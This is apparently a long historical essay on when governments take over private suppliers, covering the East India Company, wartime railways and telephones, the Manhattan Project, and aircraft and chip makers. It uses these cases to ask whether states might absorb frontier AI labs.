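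William Pitt, the next prime minister, was more careful. His India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other privy councillors, which could read the Company's papers and rewrite its orders on government, war and revenue. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments, and the shareholders kept their dividends. If absorption means that the state takes over the main decisions, most of it happened in 1784, 74 years before the Crown took India from the Company. The directors could still dismiss a governor-general, though, and in 1844 they recalled Lord Ellenborough against the cabinet's wishes.

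The Company next lost its trading business. In 1813 Parliament opened trade with India to other British merchants, who had lobbied hard for it, and let the Company keep its monopoly only on tea and on trade with China. In 1833 Parliament ended that monopoly too and ordered the Company to stop trading. The Company went on governing India in trust for the Crown, while its shareholders, now closer to bondholders than to owners, drew a fixed 10.5 percent a year from Indian taxes. An act of 1853 let the Crown appoint a third of the directors and opened the Company's civil service to competitive examination, so the directors could no longer hand out the jobs that had caused such alarm in 1783.

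In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the rebellion spread across northern India. Parliament transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown the following year. But about 10,000 of the Company's European soldiers, angry that nobody had asked for their consent, took their discharge instead of serving the Crown. The shareholders collected their dividend until the government bought them out in 1874.

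The Cairo Review predicts a similar order of events for AI labs, in which the state first gains visibility into them and takes ownership last, after a crisis. But in the Company's case this took 85 years, from the first loan in 1773 to Crown rule in 1858, and its directors resisted at most stages.

### When is it better to make than to buy?

Economists have a theory of when a government should run something itself. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny set out the standard version in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), which starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything. In their model the person running a service can put effort into two things that the contract leaves open. Effort e saves costs of c(e) but harms quality by b(e). Effort i produces improvements worth β(i). What the manager gains depends on who owns the plant:

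Private contractor: c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

Public manager: ½λ[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

The contractor can cut costs without asking anyone. He keeps all the savings and ignores the harm to quality. He has to negotiate a higher price for an improvement, and the model assumes he gets half of what it is worth. A public manager needs approval for both kinds of change. The government can also carry out some of the manager's ideas without him, so he gets only a fraction λ of that half.

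Suppose a powder maker can save £2 a barrel by using cheaper saltpetre, but the weaker powder does the navy £5 of harm. If the contract doesn't mention saltpetre, a contractor will make the switch, but a public manager won't, because nobody would approve a change that loses £3 overall. Now suppose a better process would add £4 to the value of each barrel. The contractor can expect £2 of that, and the public manager only £1 if λ is a half, so the contractor will try harder to find it.

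Private supply is therefore always cheaper in the model, but its quality can be better or worse. The case for public ownership is strong when cutting costs does serious hidden damage and innovation matters little. Competition and good inspection strengthen the case for buying from private suppliers. Hart and his co-authors think that governments should run their own armed forces, police and foreign policy, but they favor private supply for weapons production, as they do for garbage collection.

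The theory fits the British cases fairly well. The Ordnance could test muskets at its proof house in Birmingham, and it had many gunmakers to choose from. Powder was harder to check because it could go bad at sea. The theory's weakest point is its assumption that the state can run a plant once it owns it, which the Spanish foundries make hard to believe.

Oliver Williamson argued in *Public and Private Bureaucracies* (1999) that loyalty matters more than cost or quality in some government work, a concern he called "probity". His main example was foreign affairs. A diplomat's budget is small compared with the damage a disloyal diplomat can do, and a government cannot enforce loyalty through a contract. Williamson argued that a public agency protects probity best because it has secure jobs, many rules and little reward for saving money, though these features would look wasteful in a shipyard.

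The East India Company is a good example of the danger. Its employees made private fortunes while they governed on its behalf, and some of them, or the masters of its ships, even passed on British weapons that ended up with Tipu Sultan of Mysore, whom the Company was fighting. Parrott would object that people exaggerate the disloyalty of hired soldiers, and he has plenty of battlefield evidence. But Williamson's point is about contractors who have power of their own and whose interests diverge from the state's, as the Emperor feared Wallenstein's did.

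### Five conditions for a takeover

Taken together, the history and the theory suggest five conditions that make a takeover more likely:

1. The state is the main customer. Birmingham's gunmakers and the merchant shipyards had other buyers, so they could survive a peace without the government's help. Frederick's musket makers had a much harder time.
2. The supplier has no other source of capital. The East India Company accepted limits on its dividend and a new government for Bengal because it badly needed the loan.
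3. A contract cannot secure quality or loyalty. Bad powder helped to persuade the Board of Ordnance to buy mills, although it went on using contractors as well.
4. The supplier fails. This matters most when nobody else can do the job. When one shipbuilder let the navy down, a royal yard finished the work and the industry stayed private, but the Company's failures in 1772 and 1857 put the government of India in question.
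5. The activity is itself an exercise of sovereign power, such as taxing, governing or managing the currency. The tax farms, the East India Company and the Bank of England all ended up in state hands, while most gunmakers, bakers and shipbuilders did not.

These are hypotheses from a small number of cases, most of them British, and it is easy to find conditions that fit outcomes already known. The link with sovereign power looks the strongest, though the Bank of England shows that it can take centuries to lead to a takeover. The state's role as main customer looks weaker than one might expect, because a government that depends on a single supplier may protect it with privileges instead of buying it, as Spain did.

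The conditions also explain why a state wants control better than they explain why it wants ownership. Pitt left the East India Company in private hands because ownership would have brought a political fight over jobs, and he could get most of what he wanted without owning the company.

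## Which industries did governments take over in the twentieth century?

In the twentieth century, governments sometimes took over whole industries at once, usually during a war or while preparing for one. People who compare AI with such cases mostly have the American atomic industry in mind. That industry is unusual because the state paid for nearly all of it from the start. American railways, American telephones and French aircraft makers all had private owners when the state took them over.

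### Railways and telephones in the First World War

American railroads jammed in the autumn of 1917. They carried war supplies to the Atlantic ports faster than ships could take them away, and loaded cars filled the yards far inland. The companies had tried to coordinate, but they were rivals, and federal agencies gave so many shipments priority that the label meant little. On 28 December President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railroads, using a power that Congress had granted him in 1916. (Harry Truman had no such statute behind him when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him.)

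The shareholders still owned the railroads, and the government in effect rented them. A law of March 1918 guaranteed each company its average operating income from the three years to June 1917. William McAdoo, the treasury secretary, ran the lines as one system, pooling freight cars and ordering standard locomotives. By summer the jam had cleared, though the end of a very hard winter helped, and the railroads carried slightly more freight in 1918 than in 1917. But wages and prices rose faster than freight rates, and the Treasury lost more than $1 billion. The rail unions wanted the government to buy the lines, but Congress returned them to the companies on 1 March 1920 and regulated their rates and borrowing more tightly.

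The case for taking over the telephones was much weaker. In July 1918, with telegraph operators threatening to strike, Congress let the president take control of the country's telegraph and telephone systems. Wilson put them under Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, who had wanted a public telephone system for years. Control began on 1 August, about three months before the armistice, and lasted one year. AT&T's managers kept running the network under a contract that protected the company's dividends. Burleson raised long-distance rates over the protests of state regulators, with little evident improvement in service.

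### French aircraft makers

France went further and took over most of its airframe factories. In August 1936 the left-wing Popular Front government passed a law that let it nationalize arms production. Germany was rearming, and French aircraft firms were small workshops, better at building prototypes than at series production. They depended almost entirely on state orders, and many on the left believed that private arms makers profited from war scares. The air ministry took a majority of the shares in six new regional companies, which absorbed the factories. Most engine makers stayed private. The ministry kept some of the old owners as managers, including Marcel Bloch, who later took the name Dassault.

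Output did not improve at first. French factories delivered only around 40 military aircraft a month in 1937 and for much of 1938. By early 1940 they were delivering several times as many, but only after the government had placed very large orders and paid for new machine tools. Public ownership may have made the retooling easier, since a private owner had good reason not to invest for a customer who might cancel, but the orders probably mattered more. The state kept these companies, through a series of mergers, until the end of the century.

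### How the United States paid for the bomb

The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, grew out of government-funded research at universities. By May 1942 its scientific leaders were considering four ways to make the explosive material, uranium-235 or plutonium. They could not tell which would work, so they recommended pursuing all four, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history. This required building factories, and the Army Corps of Engineers took charge. In September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the Pentagon's construction, in command. On 28 December President Franklin Roosevelt approved a plan that listed $500 million in spending.

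The War Department could not openly ask Congress for that much money. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) describes how the department instead used money Congress had voted for the Corps of Engineers and for a fund called "Expediting Production", and how officials told a few members in closed sessions that these requests were large because of a secret project. Congress unknowingly authorized $800 million for the bomb in 1944, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

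By February 1945 the Manhattan Project had spent $1.2 billion and employed about 120,000 people, and members of Congress were hearing rumors of waste from their constituents. Representative Albert Engel threatened to demand an investigation. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson proposed to show him a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, and to let two senators and two congressmen visit the main sites. Engel and his colleagues were bargaining for accounts after they had already voted the money, whereas English parliaments had made accounts a condition of voting war taxes.

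Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, while the Department of Energy gives about $2.2 billion. Most of the money went on building and running factories. By the Brookings figures, 63 percent went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and 21 percent to Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, received only 4 percent.

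### State plants, private operators

The Army owned the factories but hired companies to run them, an arrangement called government-owned, contractor-operated. None of the physicists developing the first reactor in Chicago had ever run a factory, but they were disappointed to learn that a private firm would build and operate the plutonium plants.

Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont to produce plutonium, but it did not want the job. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* gives three reasons. People had called the company a war profiteer for selling gunpowder in the First World War. Its engineers doubted that the process would work. Its president, Walter Carpenter, thought an accident might devastate the whole area around the plant. Groves appealed to patriotism, and DuPont agreed to do the work for a fee of one dollar.

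DuPont refused both profit and patent rights. In return, the government covered its costs and took responsibility for the unusual hazards, and Roosevelt initialed a letter confirming this, as Groves recalls in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*. By 1950, DuPont had left Hanford and General Electric was running the plant. That year DuPont accepted the same terms for a plant to make hydrogen-bomb materials, according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*.

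Union Carbide stayed much longer. It ran K-25, the largest uranium plant at Oak Ridge, from 1943 to 1984, according to EECAP's *Oak Ridge Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, a reference page for nuclear workers claiming compensation. K-25 had cost $512 million by the end of 1945, more than a quarter of the Manhattan Project's total cost.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the plants in 1947 and kept the arrangement. In *Economy in Government Contracting*, AEC commissioner James Ramey explained around 1964 that the commission decided "what" to do and the contractor decided "how". He compared them to a board of directors and a manager. The commission set goals and budgets and approved salaries above $25,000 and, generally, subcontracts above $10,000. The government owned about $8 billion of plant and property, but only about 7,000 of the roughly 135,000 people in the program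 were AEC employees.

The contractors got their costs back plus a fixed fee, so they earned nothing extra by saving money. Ramey thought this was a strength because it gave them no reason to cut corners on safety. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model of public ownership supports that reasoning, though accidents at the weapons plants suggest it was too optimistic. To keep costs down, the commission compared its contractors with each other. For example, it hired the tire maker Goodyear to run a second big uranium site, which gave Union Carbide a rival. Goodyear had no experience with atomic energy, but the commission thought it could learn, according to Time's *Armament from Rubber to Atoms*. The number of operating staff K-25 needed fell from about 5,000 in 1958 to about 2,600 a few years later, but Ramey credits much of the drop to better technology. He was also defending his agency while the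 president wanted fewer such contracts.

### What the 1946 Act made public

After the war, Congress had to decide who would control the atomic program. The War Department's allies first proposed the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, which would have created a powerful commission with a strong military presence. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (1999) describes how scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge organized against it. They had tolerated military control of research during the war but would not accept it in peacetime, and they particularly disliked the penalties for security violations, which ran to ten years in prison. President Truman dropped the bill. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced another, which gave power to five full-time civilian commissioners. Groves thought it was weak on security, but Congress passed it and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

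Both bills assumed a government monopoly, and the dispute was over whether soldiers or civilians would run it. Groves and the scientific administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had testified that only government control could prevent misuse, and McMahon's supporters did not argue for private production of bombs.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made four kinds of things public or put them under public control:

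- Fissionable material, meaning chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. All of it became the commission's property, whoever had made it. Ordinary uranium ore could stay in private hands, but its owners needed a license to sell it.
- Plants that produced this material. Only the commission could own them, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb.
- Patents. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. The Act canceled existing patents of this kind, with compensation, and inventors had to report new discoveries to the commission.
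- Information. All data about making weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power became "restricted data" unless the commission released it. Contractors could not show it to anyone until the FBI had investigated that person.

Scientists had objected to ten-year prison terms, but the law Congress passed allowed the death penalty for passing restricted data with intent to injure the United States. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had broken while Congress was debating the bill.

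The Senate committee that wrote the Act wanted, in words Ramey quotes, to "reconcile Government monopoly" with free enterprise, so it let companies keep running the state's plants. Congress acknowledged in the Act that nobody could yet tell how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and it expected to revise the law. The commission could not license any commercial use until it had reported on the likely effects and Congress had had 90 days to consider the report.

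The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took very little private property. Most of the property it transferred went from the Army to a civilian agency. Some inventors lost patents, and in 1953 the government paid Enrico Fermi and his colleagues $300,000 for theirs. But there were no shareholders to buy out, because the law prevented a private nuclear industry from forming rather than taking over an existing one.

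### How public ownership loosened

The monopoly lasted only eight years in its original form. By 1954 Britain and the Soviet Union were building power reactors, and American companies wanted to build them too. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let these companies own reactors under license and patent civilian inventions. But it kept all special nuclear material, its name for fissionable material, in government ownership, so power companies had to lease their fuel. In a war or national emergency, the act also let the commission take back the material and order the operation of licensed plants.

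On 26 August 1964 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear fuel as well, and from 1973 it required power companies to own theirs. The government gave up little control. The 1964 law expressly preserved the government's power to regulate nuclear materials and plants, according to statutory notes on CustomsMobile, a legal reference site.

Uranium enrichment was the last big civilian step in making nuclear fuel to be privatized. A 1992 law moved it into a government corporation, which the Treasury sold to investors in July 1998 for about $1.9 billion. But the Department of Energy kept the two big enrichment plants and leased them to the company, which filed for bankruptcy protection in 2014. The government still owns the nuclear weapons plants, and contractors operate them.

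The civilian commission had physical possession of almost all the bombs under Truman, but from Eisenhower's presidency onward the armed forces held nearly every weapon, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. They still could not use one without the president's authority.

### Testing the five conditions

The five conditions for a takeover that came out of the early modern cases fit these four industries unevenly.

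| Industry | State was main customer | No other capital | Contract not enough | Supplier failed | Sovereign power | How long the state held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railways | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | 26 months |
| US telephones | No | No | No | No | No | 12 months |
| French aircraft | Yes | Largely | Yes, in the government's view | Yes | Partly | About 60 years |
| US atomic plants | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Enrichment until 1998; weapons plants to the present |

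The government took over the telephone industry even though it met none of the conditions, which counts against using them to explain why takeovers happen. An emergency law and an official who already wanted the industry were enough. The conditions seem to explain better how long a takeover lasts. The state kept the industries in which it was the main customer and gave back those that depended on sales to the public. Being the main customer had looked like a weak condition in the eighteenth century.

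There are other explanations. The railway law of 1918 set a deadline for returning the lines, while the French law of 1936 was never meant to be temporary. The politics also differed, and four cases are too few to separate these causes. Still, the atomic plants had never been privately owned, which would have made it hard to transfer them to private owners in 1946.

Supplier failure explains only some of the takeovers. The railroads failed, and arguably so did the French aircraft makers, but DuPont delivered its plutonium and the U.S. government still kept the plants.

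### How well the atomic comparison fits AI

AI resembles atomic energy in the ways that most worry governments. Both are dangerous, both could change the balance of power between states, and a rival can gain a great deal by stealing information about either. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 covered data as well as nuclear material because of this risk of theft. Belfield wants to borrow nuclear rules for AI, but he assumes that progress will keep requiring more computing power. If better algorithms or training spread over many sites made huge data centers unnecessary, a government would have no AI equivalent of Oak Ridge to own.

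The comparison is much weaker on funding. The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in 2012 prices, according to a cost breakdown on Nuclear Secrecy, a blog on the history of the bomb. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion, in dollars worth somewhat less, in a single private round in February 2026. That round valued the company at $380 billion. Amazon had already committed $8 billion to Anthropic, and Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI. Groves needed the White House because nobody else would have paid for K-25. AI labs have found investors who expect to make money from sales to businesses and the public, and a government that took over a lab would have to deal with its investors.

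The labs also have more to lose than DuPont did. DuPont could accept one dollar and give up its patents because it earned its money from nylon and other chemicals, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to go back to.

AI models also go out of date quickly, whereas plutonium stays useful for decades. jhallard, a former frontier lab employee, imagines a clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic in which the government wins access to a model that falls behind its closed competitors within three months. Staying at the frontier requires constant new training, which depends on user data and fresh investment, and a takeover could drive both away. The scenario is rather pessimistic, but the general point is hard to dispute, since the labs replace their own best models every few months.

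The railroad takeover of 1917 may be a better precedent than the atomic bomb project. The railroads had private shareholders and civilian customers, and the country could not fight without them. Wilson took over their management for the war, paid the owners and let them keep their property. A president who wanted control of AI labs in an emergency might well prefer something similar. But AI researchers can leave, unlike the track and locomotives that William McAdoo ran for Wilson. jhallard notes that California's lack of non-compete agreements lets researchers move between labs at will, and many of the most valuable researchers are already rich enough not to need the job.

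## Why did aircraft and chip makers stay private?

The US government gave the railroads back to their owners after the First World War and kept the atomic plants after the Second. It never nationalized the aircraft makers, though by 1945 it was almost their only customer and had paid for most of the factories they used. Chip makers also started out selling mainly to the government and stayed private. Lockheed still depends on government orders, while chip makers found so many civilian customers that the Pentagon's business stopped mattering much to them.

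### Factories for rent

Before the Second World War, the US government developed and made most of its weapons in its own arsenals, shipyards and laboratories, according to *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay. These facilities were far too small for a world war. Acquisition Talk's *A brief history of the munitions industrial base, and the importance of GOGOs* (2022) cites an estimate that the country's arsenals and powder plants could supply at most 5 percent of the munitions it would need. Private firms made the aircraft, but in small numbers. When President Roosevelt asked for at least 50,000 planes a year in May 1940, American companies had built about 30,000 in total since the Wright brothers first flew.

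The companies did not want to build factories on that scale. American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* describes how officials offered the engine maker Curtiss-Wright a loan for the full cost of a new plant, to be repaid only through the price of the engines it sold to the military. Curtiss-Wright refused, even though it would have kept the plant after the war. Orders might stop before it had repaid the loan, and the higher engine prices would have inflated its profits, which a law capped at 8 percent.

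Clifford Durr, a lawyer at the government's Reconstruction Finance Corporation, proposed that the state own the factories and lease them to manufacturers, who could buy them when the war ended. The state would take the risk that a factory would be worthless in peacetime and leave the manufacturer with the risk of running it badly. The Defense Plant Corporation, set up in August 1940, used this arrangement. By 1945 it had financed more than 2,300 facilities at a cost of $9.2 billion and owned 10 to 12 percent of the country's industrial capacity. Its investments accounted for 71 percent of aircraft and engine production.

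Owning the plants did not give the state much control over the companies. Auditors later complained that the corporation had not supervised its tenants carefully and could not work out how much it had invested in each plant. Alcoa, the only American producer of raw aluminum, did especially well because the government had money but needed Alcoa's knowledge of how to make aluminum on a large scale. A 1941 deal let Alcoa build all the new capacity then planned and set the price of the ore that state-owned plants had to buy. Durr thought the terms probably broke antitrust law, and he resigned that October after Bethlehem Steel also got a generous deal.

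Selling the plants took years. During the war, Time reported that the corporation's counsel could not put any plant up for sale because the military might need it again the next day. By September 1947 the government had sold property valued at about $2.1 billion, and it kept the right to take some of it back. Some buyers got bargains, such as U.S. Steel, which paid $47.5 million for a Utah steelworks that had cost around $200 million. Selling the aluminum plants changed that industry more than government ownership had, because they went mostly to two newcomers, Reynolds and Kaiser, ending Alcoa's monopoly.

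The U.S. government did not sell all the factories it built during World War II. It still owns the one in Fort Worth, Texas, where Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 fighter.

### The garrison state that did not come

In his 1941 article "The Garrison State", the political scientist Harold Lasswell argued that governments might organize whole societies for war because bombers had put every civilian in danger. "Specialists on violence" would replace businessmen as the ruling group. They would learn to run factories and manage public opinion, and they would force everyone to work and replace real elections with plebiscites. Lasswell meant this as a possibility to guard against.

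The political scientist Aaron Friedberg asked why the United States did not become a garrison state during the Cold War. In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), he argued that the Soviet threat gave officials strong reasons to raise taxes, draft young men and plan industry, but that Americans' distrust of state power held them back. The Constitution divided power among many people who could block a new agency, and business groups knew how to enlist their help. The United States built a large military that bought most of its weapons from private companies. Friedberg thought this outcome was typically American and also lucky, because competing firms made better weapons and the Soviet state exhausted its economy trying to keep up.

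The government's own factories declined steadily. The Air Force, which became independent of the Army in 1947, had no arsenals to protect and thought private firms were more inventive. In the 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara pushed the Army toward contractors too and closed the Springfield Armory, which had made Army rifles since the 1790s. The Navy's yards stopped building ships in the early 1970s and did only repair work after that.

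The history of the aircraft industry supports Friedberg up to a point. France and the United States both needed far more planes than their manufacturers could build. France took over the manufacturers, while the United States built factories and rented them out. Senator Robert Taft objected even to this, warning in June 1940 that a government corporation set up to do it would be "gone forever from the care of Congress." But Paris had just fallen, and within weeks Congress passed the bill authorizing it. Distrust of the state returned when the emergency was over.

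Industry promoted some of that distrust. The historian Mark Wilson studied business and military records for *Destructive Creation* (2016) and found a good deal of hostility toward wartime regulation. According to UNC Charlotte's *Historian's Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II* (2017), industry ran an aggressive campaign that advertised its own part in the war effort and dismissed the public sector's. If so, the anti-statism that Friedberg treats as a national tradition was partly a product of public relations, though the campaign presumably worked better on people who already half agreed.

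Another, simpler explanation is that the aircraft companies employed most of the people who could design aircraft. The United States also kept its nuclear weapons plants publicly owned, despite its distrust of state power. Friedberg's argument explains well why Washington preferred contractors when it had a choice, but is a weaker guide to what Washington does when it thinks a technology is too dangerous for private owners.

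### Living on one customer

Military aircraft orders fell by more than 90% after 1945, and the manufacturers struggled until the Korean War revived them. Over the following decades they organized their businesses around the Pentagon. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has called them "private arsenals" because the government came to depend on them for skills its own arsenals once had.

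In the fall of 1993, after the Cold War had ended, deputy defense secretary William Perry invited about two dozen defense executives to a dinner that people in the industry still call the Last Supper. He warned them that the coming cuts in Pentagon spending would be large and permanent. The Pentagon also agreed to cover part of the cost of mergers. More than 75 firms eventually became five (Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman), which together receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract obligations, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. But in 1998 the government sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, and the companies abandoned the deal.

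Lockheed Martin got 72 percent of its sales from the US government in 2025, including 63 percent from the Pentagon, according to its *Form 10-K*, the company's annual filing for investors. Most of the rest came from allied governments. The F-35 alone brought in 27 percent of sales. In August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the company "basically an arm of the US government", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick Sparks Rally in Defense Stocks After Ownership Comment* (2025). He put the government's share of its revenue at 97 percent, which was much too high, but he was right that the company depends heavily on the government.

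The filing shows how much a main customer can demand. The government can cancel a contract at any time, though it then pays for the work already done. It reviews Lockheed's accounting, purchasing and cost-estimating systems. It can let competitors use inventions that it paid Lockheed to develop. Sometimes work starts before the two sides agree on a price, and the government can then impose one, subject to appeal. Lockheed also cannot sell a fighter abroad without the government's permission.

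The state has therefore absorbed most of Lockheed's fighter business, in the sense that it makes the main decisions, without buying it. Lockheed's case suggests that being the main customer does more to explain state control than state ownership, even though it seemed to explain why states held on to French aircraft factories and American atomic plants. A government that can already specify the plane and choose the buyers gains little from owning the shares.

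Lockheed Martin also has power over the government. No other company can build the F-35, and the plane's suppliers are spread over so many states that few members of Congress would vote to cancel the program.

Lockheed's dependence on the Pentagon was not entirely its choice. It also made an airliner, the TriStar, but lost so much money on it that it ended production in 1984, even though Congress had guaranteed Lockheed's loans in 1971 and Britain had nationalized Rolls-Royce, which made the engines. Boeing's airliners sold well, so Boeing has never depended on the Pentagon as much.

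### The first buyer of the microchip

The integrated circuit, or microchip, puts many transistors and other electronic parts on a single piece of semiconductor. The American armed forces badly wanted smaller electronics in the 1950s and funded several attempts to make them. The Army spent $26 million on a program called Micromodule, mostly at the electronics company RCA, while the Navy and the Air Force backed other approaches. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) recounts that none of these produced the microchip. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first one in 1958 without government money, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild worked out how to manufacture it.

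The government was much better at buying chips than at inventing them. Early chips were so expensive that IBM, then the semiconductor firms' biggest private customer, decided against using them in its new computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer. The Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile, where weight was critical. That fall Texas Instruments won a contract for 13 custom Minuteman circuits, and by 1965 the missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user of chips, according to the Computer History Museum.

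Slomovic gives the sales and the government's share for each year, and the prices below come from the economist John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971).

| Year | Average price of a chip | Total US sales | Federal government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $31.60 | $16 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $18.50 | $41 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $8.33 | $79 million | 72% |
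| 1966 | $5.05 | $148 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $3.32 | $228 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | $312 million | 37% |

These figures are approximate. The federal share includes NASA and other civilian agencies as well as the military, and its first three values are estimates. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) put the average price in 1963 at only about $20. *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) puts the government's share of sales in 1965 at 55 percent, compared with Slomovic's 72. But both sources show the share declining, and in Langlois and Steinmueller's figures it falls to 36 percent in 1969, 20 percent in 1974 and 10 percent in 1978.

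Early government orders helped create the civilian market that later far outgrew them. Chip makers learn by making chips, so each large order lowered the cost of the next. Dividing sales by price suggests that the industry sold about 80,000 chips in 1962 and more than 130 million in 1968. The Pentagon and NASA paid high prices at the start, advanced money during the work, and insisted on a second supplier for each part, which spread the know-how to more firms. Once chips cost a few dollars, computer makers wanted them. Langlois and Steinmueller think that without military money, American firms would probably have developed like their European and Japanese rivals, which made parts for radios and other consumer goods. The Europeans in particular were late to the microchip.

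Military purchases also went to better companies than research grants did. In 1959 the government gave 78 percent of its semiconductor research money to Western Electric and eight older vacuum tube makers, which had only 37 percent of the market. But the military bought 69 percent of its semiconductors from newer firms.

### How the Pentagon lost its influence over chip makers

Federal spending on chips rose from $4 million in 1962 to $115 million in 1968 and, on Langlois and Steinmueller's figures, to about $241 million in 1974, before falling to about $208 million in 1978. But the government lost its leverage over the industry. In 1962 it could have ended the chip business by stopping its purchases, but by 1978 doing so would have reduced the industry's sales by only a tenth.

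Military work had also become unattractive to chip makers. The Pentagon wanted chips that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation, and suppliers that would keep making the same part for as long as a weapon stayed in service. Civilian customers bought far more chips and had less demanding requirements. By the late 1970s the military had trouble getting the most advanced chips, so in 1979 it started a program to develop its own, called Very High Speed Integrated Circuits. The program's cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion.

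Intel refused to take part in the military program. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices, another large chip maker, were afraid that security rules would stop them from selling civilians what they developed. The companies that did join soon had the same complaint. The Pentagon wanted its contractors to share the technology with each other but keep it from the Soviet Union, while the contractors wanted to sell the chips commercially and keep their methods from rivals. Meanwhile, Intel designed a processor with more than a million transistors at its own expense. Slomovic, writing in 1988, doubted that the next breakthrough would come from the military program.

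Engineers had worried about secrecy from the beginning. Bell Labs, which invented the transistor in 1947, feared that the military would classify it, so it told the military only a week before it told the public. Bell Labs could wait that long because it had paid for the research itself.

### Inventions made to order

In *The Pursuit of Power* (1982), the historian William McNeill used the term "command technology" for weapons that nobody would invent without a state to pay for them. For most of the nineteenth century, inventors had brought new weapons to officials, who often turned them down. In the 1880s the British Admiralty, worried about small, fast torpedo boats, instead began paying for a gun that did not yet exist and that no civilian would buy. It specified how quickly the gun should fire and left private companies to work out how to build it.

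Katherine Epstein took the idea further in *Torpedo* (2014), a history of the weapon in Britain and the United States. Torpedoes were so complicated that navies had to help pay for experiments, and sometimes their own officers contributed inventions, which made it hard to say who owned the result. The American manufacturer E. W. Bliss wanted to offer a torpedo to foreign buyers, but the US Navy objected because part of the design had come from the Navy. The Supreme Court sided with the government in 1918. Epstein argues that paying for an invention gives the state a claim on the knowledge behind it, which buying a finished product does not.

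This idea fits aircraft well, since there has never been a civilian market for stealth fighters, but it fits chips badly. The military had made clear that it wanted smaller electronics, and Kilby had it in mind as a customer, but it had not ordered the microchip or paid for it. Texas Instruments and Fairchild could therefore license their patents to anyone who would pay.

### Which path would an AI lab follow?

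Frontier labs look much more like chip makers than like Lockheed. Private investors paid for their models, and most of their revenue comes from businesses and the public, with only a small part from defense contracts. In one respect the labs are even further from the state than chip makers were. The Pentagon was the chip industry's first big customer and influenced it for years before civilian buyers became the main market, but the labs already had a civilian business when the Pentagon began buying from them. Its position with the labs today is therefore closer to its position with Intel in 1979 than with Texas Instruments in 1962.

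The comparison is weak in one respect, because AI labs usually keep more control over their product after a sale than chip makers do. A chip works for whoever holds it and its maker cannot take it back, whereas an AI lab usually keeps updating its model and sets rules for its use. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over such rules. The Pentagon therefore has a reason to want a say over a lab even when it buys very little.

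Several things could push a lab from the chip path onto the aircraft path. The most obvious is that civilian customers disappoint it, as airlines disappointed Lockheed. Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026) argues that this is already happening and that AI firms see defense money as a hedge against "dismal profits". Its main evidence is a 2025 study that found 95 percent of organizations were getting no return on their generative AI spending. The study is a weak basis for a forecast because it measures what customers had gained by 2025, not what they will pay the labs. Still, a lab that has committed itself to enormous data centers would find it very hard to turn down a dependable government customer.

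The state could also start ordering models that no civilian wants, such as those trained on classified intelligence to plan military operations. These would be command technology in McNeill's sense, and the government would have the kind of claim on them that the Navy had on Bliss's torpedo. A lab could probably keep such work in a separate division, as Boeing does with its fighters, as long as its civilian models stayed the larger business.

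A modern Defense Plant Corporation could build data centers and lease them to the labs, taking on much the same risk as in 1940, that expensive plants might turn out to be worthless. This probably wouldn't by itself bind the labs to the state, since the wartime factories didn't bind the companies that used them. Reynolds and Kaiser bought wartime aluminum plants and sold the metal to the public. The factory in Fort Worth stayed in government hands because it went on making warplanes.

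Mergers could make it more or less likely that the state absorbs AI labs. If training costs reduced the field to one or two labs, the government would worry more about losing access, but it would also have no other supplier to turn to, as with Alcoa.

The quickest way for the state to become a lab's main customer is to restrict the lab's sales. Lockheed's fighters have few possible buyers partly because the law limits who may have them. If the government barred a lab from selling its best models to the public, the only customers left would be the government and whomever it approved. The Fable 5 directive of June 2026 cut off only foreign nationals, yet Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone. A lasting order of that kind could make the state the main customer within weeks, even if the Pentagon never raised its spending.

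## How much does the military buy from AI labs, and on what terms?

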